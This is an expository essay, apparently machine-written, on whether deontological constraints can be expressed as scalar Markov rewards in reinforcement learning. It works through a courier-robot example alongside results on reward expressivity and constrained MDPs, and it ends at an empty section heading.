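# Can deontological constraints be expressed as scalar Markov rewards?

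## Constraints, rewards, and three tests of expression

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deontological moral theories, some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good than the alternatives. The obvious first way to make an agent respect a rule against such acts is to write the rule into the reward. Whether this works depends on the kind of rule and on how much the reward must get right to count as expressing it.

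### The decision process and its reward

For example, a courier robot carries parcels from a depot to customers. It receives a reward of 6 for each delivery by road. It receives 10 if it takes a faster route through a private garden, whose owner has not agreed to this.

Researchers model problems like this one as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which an MDP has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the courier, a state might record the robot's position and the parcel on board. At the garden gate, the robot's actions are to stay on the road or to cross.

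A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each available action. Such a policy is stationary, meaning that the same state always brings the same choice (or the same odds), whatever happened earlier. It is deterministic if it never randomises. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

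G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, which designers typically set at 0.9 or higher. With γ = 0.9 and each delivery counted as one step, a robot that always keeps to the road has a return of 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 60. A robot that always crosses the garden has a return of 100. A policy is optimal if it maximizes the return, or the expected return when chance plays a part. A standard learner given only these rewards will end up crossing the garden on every delivery.

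Much of the argument about what rewards can express depends on the terms *scalar* and *Markov*. A reward is scalar if it is a single number, so the value of the delivery and the wrong of the trespass must be combined in that number if both are to count. It is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, not on how the agent reached the current state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons for studying Markov rewards. They are the norm in the field. They match the way economists and biologists use a number for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the price of a solar panel. And the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that a reward defined on whole histories may be infeasible to learn.

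The idea that such a signal is enough for any purpose is called the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of "a received scalar signal (reward)". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who stated it in 2004 and repeated it in his textbook with Andrew Barto. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, and if every goal amounts to maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Some researchers in the field are uneasy with the hypothesis, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the dogmas that have shaped the discipline.

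Sutton does not specify that the reward must be Markov. If an agent's preferences over histories, and over gambles on histories, obey the usual axioms of expected utility, then some utility function represents them. Bowling and colleagues point out that the designer can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility that the step produces. This reward is a single number, and its sum reproduces the preferences, but computing it may require remembering everything that has happened. Standard learners use a Markov reward, which needs a further assumption about how preferences carry over from one moment to the next.

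### Prohibitions and goals

The reward hypothesis is about goals and purposes. The best-known account of deontological constraints begins by denying that they are goals.

McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use "constraint" for a moral restriction that may require an agent not to maximise the good, and that does not arise from a special relationship to someone. Their examples are prohibitions on lying, torture and killing innocent people. The most familiar form of the idea comes from the political philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), who contrasts two ways of caring about rights in a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* on moral constraints and moral goals. A person might try to make violations of rights as rare as possible, whoever commits them, or might treat other people's rights as limits on what he or she may do. Nozick calls the first view a "utilitarianism of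 rights" and describes rights in the second as "side constraints upon the actions to be done", as quoted in a University at Buffalo course guide.

The two attitudes require different actions when one violation would prevent several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* sets out the standard case. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop this only by killing B, who threatens nobody. If A's aim were to minimise killings, A ought to kill B. Under a side constraint, A may not kill B, even though W will then kill three people, violating the same constraint each time.

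On the usual reading, a side constraint forbids a violation even when committing it would prevent the agent's own later violations. Suppose a map update is on the far side of the garden, and without it the courier robot will cross other people's gardens by mistake five times next week. A robot that aims to minimize its own crossings will cross the garden once to fetch the update, while a robot under a side constraint will stay out.

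Many philosophers find this paradoxical, because if killing is so bad, one killing would seem preferable to three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the apparent paradox to two consequentialist ideas, that an act is wrong because of its bad results and that bad results add up across people, so three deaths outweigh one. Nozick rejects the second idea. He argues that people lead separate lives and that "no moral balancing act can take place among us". According to the encyclopedia, he offers suggestive material for the step from separate lives to strict prohibitions, but no compelling case. Even so, his argument shows the source of the tension with reinforcement learning, since a return by definition balances a loss at one step against gains at others. Some philosophers reply that one can restate any duty as an instruction to bring about the best outcome under a suitably chosen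 ranking, a move they call consequentialising.

Constraints of Nozick's type make a designer's task easier in one way. When every rule is a prohibition and the agent can always refrain from acting, at least one course of action breaks no rule. In an example from Pomona College lecture notes, a sheriff could save several innocent people by killing one. He is forbidden to kill that person, and he may save the others by other means but has no duty to, so he never faces two conflicting requirements.

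Deontologists disagree about how strict constraints are. McNaughton and Rawling cite Roman Catholic moral theology for the absolute view, on which one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Others hold that a constraint always weighs heavily but gives way when breaking it is the only means of avoiding catastrophe. On this threshold view, the courier may cross the garden to deliver a drug that someone will die without, but not to save four minutes. Critics complain that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. The absolute view also faces objections. Nozick mentions in a footnote the possible exception of avoiding "catastrophic moral horror", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he never explains why rights should otherwise always prevail. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter in a volume on Nozick,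 argues that his discussion slides illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely", and so from a weighty constraint to an absolute one.

In most of his book, Nozick holds that nobody may use what belongs to another person without that person's consent, but in the fourth chapter he allows some crossings of a person's moral boundaries without consent if whoever crosses pays full compensation. Lawyers call the first a property rule and the second a liability rule. A liability rule lets the courier cross a garden and pay for the flattened tulips, whereas a property rule requires the owner's permission, and no later payment makes up for the lack of it. Nozick conceded that a system of crossing and compensating "embodies the use of persons as means". On the face of it, a deduction from the robot's reward for each crossing looks much more like a liability rule.

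### Four forms of constraint

Moral philosophers study how strict a constraint is and why it binds. Whether a reward function can express the constraint depends more on the constraint's form, meaning what one must know to tell whether the agent has broken it.

**A ban on an action in a state**, such as "do not cross the garden," concerns only the current state and the action taken there. An observer who sees the robot at the gate and sees which way it goes can tell whether it obeyed, without knowing what happened earlier or how likely any later outcome is.

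**A norm that depends on history.** In one variant of the courier example, the round passes two gardens, and the robot may cross either but not both. Whether it may enter the second garden depends on what it did at the first, and a state that records only position and parcel leaves this out. In another variant, the owner can give permission. Crossing is permitted if she said yes this morning and is a trespass if she did not, although the robot, the gate and the parcel look the same in both cases. Promises and debts depend on history in the same way. Abel and colleagues give a simpler example, an agent on a grid with the task "always move the same direction". The agent may keep going north or keep going east, but it may not mix the two, and its coordinates do not show which way it has been going.

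**A limit on the probability of a violation.** A narrow path runs along the fence between the road and the garden. A delivery by this path earns a reward of 10, the same as the short cut, but each time there is a chance p that the robot stumbles into the garden. Taking the path risks a trespass but is not itself one. A designer might tolerate the risk when p is small, and would then state the rule as a limit on the probability of a trespass. The limit must specify a period as well as a probability, because the risk accumulates. At p = 0.01 per delivery, the chance of at least one stumble in a hundred deliveries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63 per cent. No single trajectory can show whether the robot has kept the rule, because the rule limits a probability, which is a property of the policy, and a trajectory shows only whether a stumble occurred.

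Setting the ceiling at zero, as an absolutist might to avoid these problems, forbids every available action if each carries some risk to the garden. Even a robot on the road can skid through a hedge. In that case, unlike in the sheriff's, an agent can't always comply with the constraint by holding back.

**A norm about what remains possible.** Skalse and Abate draw attention to instructions such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent must keep the option of returning, whether or not it uses it. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophers' distinction between what is the case and what could or must be. For the courier, the rule might be never to enter a yard from which it cannot get back to the depot. Whether it can get back depends on how the world works, for example on whether the gate locks behind it, and you may not be able to tell from a record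 of where the robot went. Everyday morality has similar duties. A person who has promised to be on call tonight does wrong by boarding a long flight, even if nobody phones. Skalse and Abate also have a practical reason for such rules. Designers often train robots in simulators that understate dangers, and a robot that keeps away from risky states, not just unsafe ones, has some margin for the simulator's mistakes.

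### What it takes to express a constraint

A reward might "express" a constraint in at least three senses, which make increasing demands on it:

1. A desired policy is optimal under the reward.
2. Exactly the acceptable policies are optimal under the reward.
3. The reward ranks all policies correctly, bad ones included.

In each test, only the reward may vary, while the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor stay fixed. A designer who extends the state to record the owner's permission may well be doing something sensible, but has changed the problem and so has not found a reward for the original one.

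Any deterministic stationary policy passes test 1. Skalse and Abate call the question "rather trivial" on this definition, because the reward can be 0 for the action the policy selects in each state and −1 for every other action. An agent then loses reward only by departing from the policy. (No reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, as an example from Abel and colleagues illustrates, but such policies produce the same behaviour.) If other policies may also be optimal, the test is even easier to pass, because a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal.

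This test is so easy to pass that it tells a designer little. To write the reward, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state, which leaves the agent little to learn. Bowling and colleagues have a related worry that any definition of a goal in terms of behaviour reduces the agent's intelligence to carrying out the policy that defines the goal, and they start instead from preferences over histories. The courier's reward under this construction also no longer contains the figures 6 and 10, and it rewards following a plan that somebody else worked out.

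Test 2 is closer to how prohibitions work, since a prohibition usually leaves several options open. A rule against crossing the garden, for example, doesn't determine which of several roads a courier should take to the customer. Abel and colleagues capture this with a *set of acceptable policies*, or SOAP, which is any non-empty set of deterministic policies. On their main reading, a reward realises the set if all the acceptable policies have the same expected return from the start state and every other policy has strictly less. Their looser reading, range-SOAP, lets acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each is within some margin of the best and has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. This suits a courier with a job to do as well as a rule to keep, because some permitted routes earn more than others and the designer wants the robot to prefer them. Markov rewards can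 realise some sets only on the looser reading, and cannot realise others on either.

Skalse and Abate prefer test 3 for a practical reason. In a complex environment, such as most of robotics, training rarely finds the best policy and instead stops at a decent one. If a reward puts the right policy first but ranks the others wrongly, the trained robot could therefore earn a high score and still behave badly. Only a reward that ranks the imperfect policies properly guards against this. Abel and colleagues reach a similar view from a textbook grid world that has a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is just "follow the optimal policy", then walking straight into the fire and idling at the start are both merely not optimal, and the task definition doesn't distinguish them. Abel and colleagues also study trajectory orderings, which rank courses of events directly. These allow instructions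 like reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

The practical case for test 3 seems strong, but it requires a ranking of forbidden policies, which deontology does not obviously supply. A side constraint only sorts policies into permitted and forbidden. Earnings from deliveries can then order the permitted ones. If a robot that trespasses once a month ranks above one that trespasses every day, the forbidden policies are ranked by the goal of minimizing violations, which Nozick carefully distinguished from a constraint. If all forbidden policies rank equal, a half-trained robot gains nothing by trespassing less. Abel and colleagues' version of the test accepts partial orderings, so a designer could also leave the forbidden policies uncompared. But then the constraint gives no guidance on which of them a robot should end up with if training stops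 before it reaches a permitted one.

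## Norms and orderings that no Markov reward captures

In 2021 Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed as a Markov reward. In their set-up, Alice, a designer, chooses a task and then looks for a reward that conveys it to Bob, a standard reinforcement learner who maximises whatever reward she gives him. There may be no such reward, even if Alice knows exactly what she wants, knows the environment perfectly and can use any reward values she likes.

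### Three kinds of task

Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, a full or partial ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of fixed length N. A reward realises a trajectory ordering if the discounted returns over those N steps fall in the same order. On the strict reading, where all acceptable policies must tie, a set of acceptable policies is a policy ordering with two ranks.

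Theorem 4.1 of the paper shows that, for each kind of task, at least one environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward realises. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the result in a stronger form, that every finite environment has some acceptable set that no Markov reward expresses. This is slightly too strong, because such sets first arise in environments with two states. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 0 for each acceptable action and −1 for every other action expresses any acceptable set.

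### Both gardens or neither

Suppose the courier's round passes two gardens. Both owners put up with the robot's short cut, but each would resent being the only one whose lawn it crosses. The designer therefore wants the robot to cross both gardens or neither. Whatever the robot does at one gate, it reaches the next gate one step later, so its policy does not affect its visits to the two gates.

With γ = 0.9, the visits to the first gate have a total discounted weight of w₁ = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … ≈ 5.26, and those to the second have w₂ = γ + γ³ + … ≈ 4.74. Let c₁ and r₁ be the rewards for crossing and for keeping to the road at the first gate, and c₂ and r₂ the same at the second. The four deterministic policies then have these returns:

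J(cross, cross) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

J(road, road) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

J(cross, road) = w₁c₁ + w₂r₂

J(road, cross) = w₁r₁ + w₂c₂

The two uniform policies together contain the same four terms as the two mixed ones, so

J(cross, cross) + J(road, road) = J(cross, road) + J(road, cross).

No choice of rewards can make both uniform policies strictly better than both mixed ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right. If the two uniform policies tie for best, the mixed policies tie with them. The looser reading of an acceptable set doesn't help, because it also requires every acceptable policy to beat every unacceptable one. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help either, since only the reward's average for each state and action enters the sum.

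Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this norm, in which the agent must choose each action in exactly one of two states. They compare it to the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The same sum shows that no Markov reward captures the corresponding ordering of two-step trajectories.

The courier pays or collects at the second gate without regard to what it did at the first, whereas the norm makes the second crossing right or wrong depending on the first. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the axiom they add to the usual ones for expected utility. Under a Markov reward, the value of a course of events is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Putting the same first step in front of two continuations can therefore shrink the difference between them, but cannot reverse it. The courier's norm does reverse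 it, because crossing the second garden is better after a first crossing and worse after the road. (If the state also recorded what the robot did at the first gate, the difficulty would go away, but that is a different decision process.)

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a geometric version. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted expected visits to each state-action pair. A scalar reward with a pass mark makes a straight cut through this space, and Miura shows that some cut separates the good policies from the bad exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. (The convex hull of a set of points is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them.) The courier's four policies are the corners of a rectangle, with the two uniform policies diagonally opposite. The convex hull of each pair is therefore a diagonal, and the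 diagonals cross, so no straight cut separates the uniform policies from the mixed ones.

The assumption about visits simplifies the arithmetic, but the failure doesn't depend on it. Abel and colleagues point out that their XOR task is inexpressible for any transition probabilities and any discount factor. This follows from a standard fact about Markov decision processes, that any suboptimal policy can be made optimal by changing the action in one state at a time without ever lowering its value. If the good policies are strictly better than the bad ones, such a path from an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be linked by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in a single state. "Cross both" and "cross neither" differ in two states, and both policies in between are forbidden. "Always move the same direction" fails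 in the same way, since going north everywhere and going east everywhere differ in every cell of the grid.

A more natural norm is that the robot may cross either garden but not both. Three of the four policies are then acceptable, and a straight line can separate their corners from the fourth. If the robot earns 1 for each stretch of road and 0 for each crossing, the acceptable policies have returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and crossing both has a return of 0. This works only on the looser reading, and it makes never crossing the best policy. A designer might want the robot to use the one short cut it is allowed, but no Markov reward can favor each single crossing over crossing neither and still discourage crossing both. Crossing only the first garden beats crossing neither only if c₁ is greater than r₁, and crossing only the second does so only if c₂ is greater than r₂. If both conditions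 hold, crossing both has the highest return.

Norms of fair procedure raise a related problem. Skalse and Abate observe that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper, and scissors with equal probability" the unique optimal policy. Likewise, if two customers have equal claims to the first delivery, a designer may want the robot to toss a coin. The return from tossing the coin is the average of the returns from the two fixed choices, so it can't be higher than both. At best all three tie, in which case the robot may still favour the same customer every day.

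The most familiar deontological constraints, such as those against killing and lying, do not look like XOR, but norms of equal treatment, taking turns and using up a limited permission do.

### A rule for a gate the robot never reaches

Abel and colleagues give a second, much weaker counterexample. Its task accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can separate the two.

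For the courier, this would be a rule about what the robot *would* do at a gate that is not on its round. That may well matter to someone judging character, since a person who would lie if asked is perhaps worse than one who would not, even if nobody ever asks. But a constraint on conduct does not distinguish between the two. Miura's consistency condition excludes such cases by requiring that no acceptable policy have the same expected visits as an unacceptable one. Bowling and colleagues also exclude them, because they derive preferences between policies from the histories the policies produce, which are the same here. A critic of the reward hypothesis should use the two gardens as the counterexample instead.

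### Bans that a reward can express

The rule "do not cross the garden", by contrast, passes test 2. The designer can list the forbidden pairs of state and action and set the reward to −1 for each breach and 0 otherwise. A policy that never breaks the rule then has a return of exactly 0, while one that breaks it with any positive probability has a negative return, so the optimal policies are exactly those that comply.

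This requires each state to have at least one permitted action, since otherwise there may be no compliant policy. The states must also be reachable. A policy that would cross at some gate but never brings the robot there loses no reward, so the designer has to count it as compliant.

Skalse and Abate show that, leaving aside states a policy never reaches, a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if one can define it by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. One direction of the proof uses the reward just described. For the other, all optimal policies share the same optimal values, so an action that is optimal in a state remains so whatever optimal actions the agent takes elsewhere. Any combination of optimal actions is therefore also an optimal policy, so a rule that permits two policies but not their mixtures, such as the both-or-neither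 rule, cannot pass.

The proviso about permitted actions also determines whether a side constraint differs in practice from the goal of making violations rare. If the robot can always comply, both lead to a return of 0 and the same conduct. But suppose that the robot will wander into five gardens next week unless it crosses a garden today to get a map update. If those later crossings count as breaches and the robot will have no way to avoid them, no policy has a return of 0. The robot then crosses once today to prevent five crossings later, unless discounting makes the five later penalties smaller in total than today's one. Nozick's side constraint forbids this conduct. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a breach before writing the reward. Penalizing only breaches that the robot could have avoided at the time restores the constraint, and the robot stays out of the garden.

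On test 3, the same reward ranks forbidden policies by their expected number of breaches, with later breaches weighing less. The reward does not depend on deliveries, so a compliant robot that stays in the depot all day scores as well as one that works. How large the penalty must be once the robot is also rewarded for deliveries is a separate question.

### How to find out whether a reward exists

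For a small environment, Alice can use a procedure from Abel and colleagues that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The procedure works because a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by the policy's discounted expected visits. The environment and the policy fix these weights, so only the rewards are unknown. Requiring one policy to be better than another is then a linear inequality in the rewards, and a standard linear program can solve many such inequalities at once.

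A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies every inequality that allows ties, so the program also contains a margin, ε. It requires the good policies to tie and each bad policy to fall short of them by at least ε, and it makes ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the program has found a reward. For the courier, let v be the common return of the two uniform policies. The program requires

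J(cross, road) + ε ≤ v and J(road, cross) + ε ≤ v.

Adding these gives 2v + 2ε ≤ 2v, because the two mixed returns also sum to 2v. So ε cannot exceed 0, and the program correctly reports failure.

Comparing every good policy with every bad one is infeasible in larger problems, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Abel and colleagues instead compare the good policies only with a "fringe" of bad policies that differ from some good one in a single state. This is enough because any path of improvements from a bad policy to an optimal one has to pass through the fringe, so a bad policy outside the fringe can be no better than some policy in it. The procedure then runs in polynomial time. For policy orderings, however, the problem becomes NP-hard if Alice may use only a fixed, finite set of reward values. In every version, she must also know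 the transition probabilities and specify the task policy by policy, which the designer of a real robot usually cannot do.

### Random tasks in small environments

Abel and colleagues used this procedure to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random acceptable sets and counted how many some reward could realise. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and each acceptable set contained two policies. They then varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set and its "spread", a measure of how much its policies differ.

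In nearly all conditions, some sets were inexpressible. More were expressible on the looser reading than on the strict one. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as they became more spread out. The chain argument predicts the second trend, because policies that differ in many states need many acceptable intermediates.

The experiment shows that the failures also occur outside specially built examples. It doesn't show how often a norm is inexpressible, because a random set of policies doesn't resemble a norm. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of policies. If the agent visits every state under every policy, a reward can make both policies in a pair optimal, and no others, only when the two differ in a single state. This is true of 324 pairs, or one in ten. A ban on one action in one state permits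 54 of the 81 policies and is always expressible. Only 12 of the approximately 2 × 10²¹ sets of 54 policies are bans of this kind, so random sampling will practically never draw the sets that moral rules most often pick out. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward the procedure designed. It used the textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent's moves slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent was to steer at right angles to its intended path and let a slip carry it forward. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of the two policies under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.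 The result is encouraging for norms of caution that a reward can express, although, as the paper notes, the acceptable set already contained much knowledge about what to do.

### One norm in several environments

So far the designer has known the environment and could choose a reward to fit it. Abel and colleagues consider a designer who doesn't know which of several environments the agent will face. They prove that a task can be realisable in each of two environments even though no single reward realises it in both (Theorem 4.7).

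In a version of their example, a robot starts at a junction and rolls at random into a lane or a garden. It has two drive commands, A and B. In one model, A keeps the robot where it is and B takes it through the hedge to the other place. In the other model, the effects of A and B are swapped. The acceptable policies give command A in the lane and B in the garden. In the first model, these commands bring the robot to the lane and keep it there, so a reward of +1 for the lane and −1 for the garden realises the task. In the second model, the same commands keep it in the garden, so the rewards have to be reversed.

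The proof for this example covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, a limitation the paper acknowledges. If the reward may also depend on the action, the designer can give 0 for A in the lane and for B in the garden, and −1 for the wrong command in either place, which works in both models. More generally, a ban on listed state-action pairs carries over unchanged from one environment to another, as long as the two provisos still hold.

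Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on actions, and one is easy to construct for policy orderings. Suppose crossing both gardens must rank exactly equal to crossing neither, and crossing only the first must rank higher. The gain at the first gate must then cancel the loss at the second, and the rewards needed depend on how often the robot passes each gate. The old rewards no longer balance on a round that passes the second gate more often, so rules that weigh one thing exactly against another are more fragile than prohibitions.

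A designer with a finite list of possible environments can pool the inequalities from all of them in one linear program, which will find a common reward if one exists. The designer can't do this if the list is open-ended.

### Rules about what remains possible

Expressivity results usually allow the reward to be chosen separately for each environment. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying objectives on this basis in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce all the policy orderings that the other can. They find no formalism that is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise. Whether a reward can express a rule about what the agent remains *able* to do depends on whether it can be chosen separately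 for each environment.

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's whole transition function. An example is a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start. Their Theorem 3 shows that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies just as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on the transition function makes no real difference.

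The first part holds because, once the transition function is fixed, the modal reward is a number for each state and action, and the designer can write those numbers down as an ordinary reward. The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous", so it matters only if some natural rules are non-vacuous. One such rule is that the courier must always be able to return to the depot. Suppose a customer lives in a walled yard, and the robot can either deliver there and park for the rest of the day or stay on the road. In one town the yard gate stays open, and in another it locks behind the robot, though nothing in the state records this. A robot that parks never tries the gate, so it goes through the same states and actions in both towns, as does a robot that stays on the road. Any ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same return in both towns and ranks the two policies the same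 way. The designer wants parking to rank higher where the gate stays open, because the robot makes a delivery, and lower where the gate locks, because the robot can't return to the depot.

By the theorem, an ordinary reward can express the rule in each town, even on test 3, but no single reward can express it across all of them. Skalse and Abate think that expressing it in one environment is not enough, because the designer would first have to work out every state from which the robot can get back, and the point of reinforcement learning is to give an agent a task in an environment that nobody has mapped. This seems right for a robot in an unfamiliar town, but less persuasive where the designer has a good simulator or map. A computer can then list the inescapable yards by a routine search, and the modal rule becomes an ordinary ban on entering them. However, any errors in the map carry over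 to the ban, and these rules appeal to designers partly because maps and simulators contain mistakes.

Skalse and Abate also sketch a way for the agent to learn such a rule. Alongside its main task, the agent would learn a second value function that estimates how well it could get back to the start from each state if it tried. The reward for the main task would then be multiplied by a factor that falls to zero where return is impossible. They expect this to work but have neither implemented nor tested it. As a way of imposing a constraint, it has two weaknesses. If the main task penalizes the robot for time, multiplying the penalty by zero gives the robot a reason to enter a locked yard. And a robot that learns by trial and error may have to get locked in before it learns that an unfamiliar gate locks.

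## Why a limit on violations cannot be folded into the task reward

The courier robot earns 10 per delivery on the fence path, the same as on the short cut through the garden, but on the fence path it sometimes stumbles over the boundary. Suppose it stumbles with probability p = 0.1 per delivery, and the designer will accept stumbles on at most 5 per cent of deliveries on average. The best policy within this limit is easy to calculate, but no single Markov reward expresses both the limit and the goal of high earnings.

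### A cap of 5 per cent

The usual model for such problems is the constrained MDP. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but several reward functions. One of them, r₀, sets the objective, and the others, r₁ to rₙ, restrict what policies may do. If Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π under rᵢ, the problem is to

maximise J₀(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n,

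where the designer chooses the thresholds θᵢ. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, thinks that most real problems are easiest to state with several objectives. His examples include a car that must be safe, efficient and comfortable, and a government that wants to slow a virus without stopping the economy.

For the courier, r₀ is the earnings and r₁ is −1 for each stumble and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, all deliveries together have a discounted weight of 10, so a cap of 5 per cent corresponds to a threshold of −0.5. Averages per delivery are easier to follow and give the same answer. If the robot takes the fence path with probability q and the road otherwise, then

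average earnings = 6 + 4q

average stumbles = 0.1q.

The cap requires q ≤ 0.5, and earnings rise with q, so the best policy takes the fence path half the time and earns 8. (Crossing the garden on purpose earns no more than the fence path and trespasses every time, so the robot has no use for it.)

Suppose the designer drops the cap and deducts a penalty λ for each stumble. The road is still worth 6, and the fence path is worth 10 − 0.1λ. If λ is below 40, the robot always takes the fence path and stumbles on 10 per cent of deliveries, twice the permitted rate. If λ is above 40, it always takes the road and earns 6 per delivery, 2 less than the best policy the cap allows. If λ is exactly 40, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 6. The half-and-half policy is then optimal, which passes test 1, but always taking the fence path is also optimal and violates the cap.

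A different reward would not help, because under any reward a mixture of two options, like the coin toss between two customers, is never strictly better than both.

The cap is easy to express on its own. If the only reward is −1 per stumble, every policy within the cap has a higher return than every policy beyond it, so the reward passes the looser reading of test 2. But this reward gives the robot no reason to leave the depot, and the difficulty comes from combining the cap with the task.

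The same difficulty arises if the robot keeps count instead of flipping a coin. It could alternate between the road and the fence path, starting with the road. This keeps it within the cap and gives a return of about 79, just short of the 80 it gets with the coin. A penalty of 40 does not favour this schedule either, because every schedule has the same return under that penalty.

### The right penalty and the wrong policy

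Szepesvári's general argument concerns Lagrange multipliers, the textbook method for optimising under constraints. The method adds each constraint to the objective at a price λ. For the courier this gives

L(q, λ) = 6 + 4q + λ(0.05 − 0.1q).

We can treat this as a game in which the robot chooses q to maximize L and an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to minimize it. If q is above 0.5, the bracket is negative, so the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If q is below 0.5, the opponent sets λ to 0, and L is 6 + 4q, which is less than 8. The robot's best choice is therefore q = 0.5, which guarantees that L is 8. The opponent's best choice is λ = 40, because L is then 8 for every q.

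Giving the robot r₀ + λr₁ as an ordinary reward does not guarantee a solution to the constrained problem, even with the optimal λ. Szepesvári calls the belief that it does the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some constrained MDPs, including the courier's, every deterministic stationary policy either breaks the limit or is worse than the best randomised one. In these cases, the merged reward must therefore have optimal policies that do not solve the original problem. At λ = 40, the formula gives the correct value, 8, for every q, so it cannot be used to choose q.

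He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob will play each move a third of the time, she can expect to break even whatever she plays. She still has a reason to randomise, because Bob could exploit any other pattern if he noticed it. In the same way, q = 0.5 is special only against an opponent who can change λ in response, and a fixed reward keeps λ constant.

Constrained MDPs are still not hard to solve. Returns are linear in a policy's expected discounted visits to each state-action pair, so a linear program can find the best visits, and the designer can compute the policy from them. Stationary policies suffice if they may randomise, because for any policy with memory, some stationary policy has the same expected discounted visits. With n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, so a courier with one cap needs to randomise at no more than one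 junction.

Some designers will not want any randomisation. Szepesvári points out that it is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. But without it, deciding whether any policy meets the limits becomes NP-hard. The proof encodes a routing problem as a constrained MDP. Suppose a town has N places and a robot earns 1 each time it leaves the depot. If the robot comes back to the depot every N steps, its return is 1/(1 − γᴺ), and a lower and an upper limit can together require exactly this return. A deterministic stationary policy meets both limits only if it visits each place once per tour. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.

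### Credit for harmless days

In an ordinary MDP, at least one policy is best from every starting state. A constrained MDP may have no such policy, because the limit applies to violations averaged over the possible starting states.

Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot on some days to the district with the fence path and on others to the town centre, which has no gardens. The cap of 5 per cent covers all its deliveries. If the robot works only in the garden district, it may take the fence path on half its deliveries. If it spends a fifth of its days in the centre, it may take the path on 62.5 per cent of its deliveries in the garden district, and if it spends half its days in the centre, it may take the path on all of them.

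Szepesvári shows the same effect with two states and an agent that cares only about its first step. Moving from the left state to the right one counts −1 towards the limit, starting on the right counts +1, and the expected total must not be negative. An agent that always starts on the left must stay there. One that starts on the left with probability 0.6 does best to stay with probability 1/3 and move with probability 2/3, because the times it starts on the right offset the −1 for each move.

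This is morally odd, because a householder beside the fence faces a higher risk because the robot was harmless somewhere else, even though the robot's situation at the fence is the same in every case. A cap on the average rate lets an agent offset a trespass with earlier good conduct, which a side constraint in Nozick's sense does not allow. This suggests that the cap is closer to the goal of keeping violations rare.

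### A reward that changes during training

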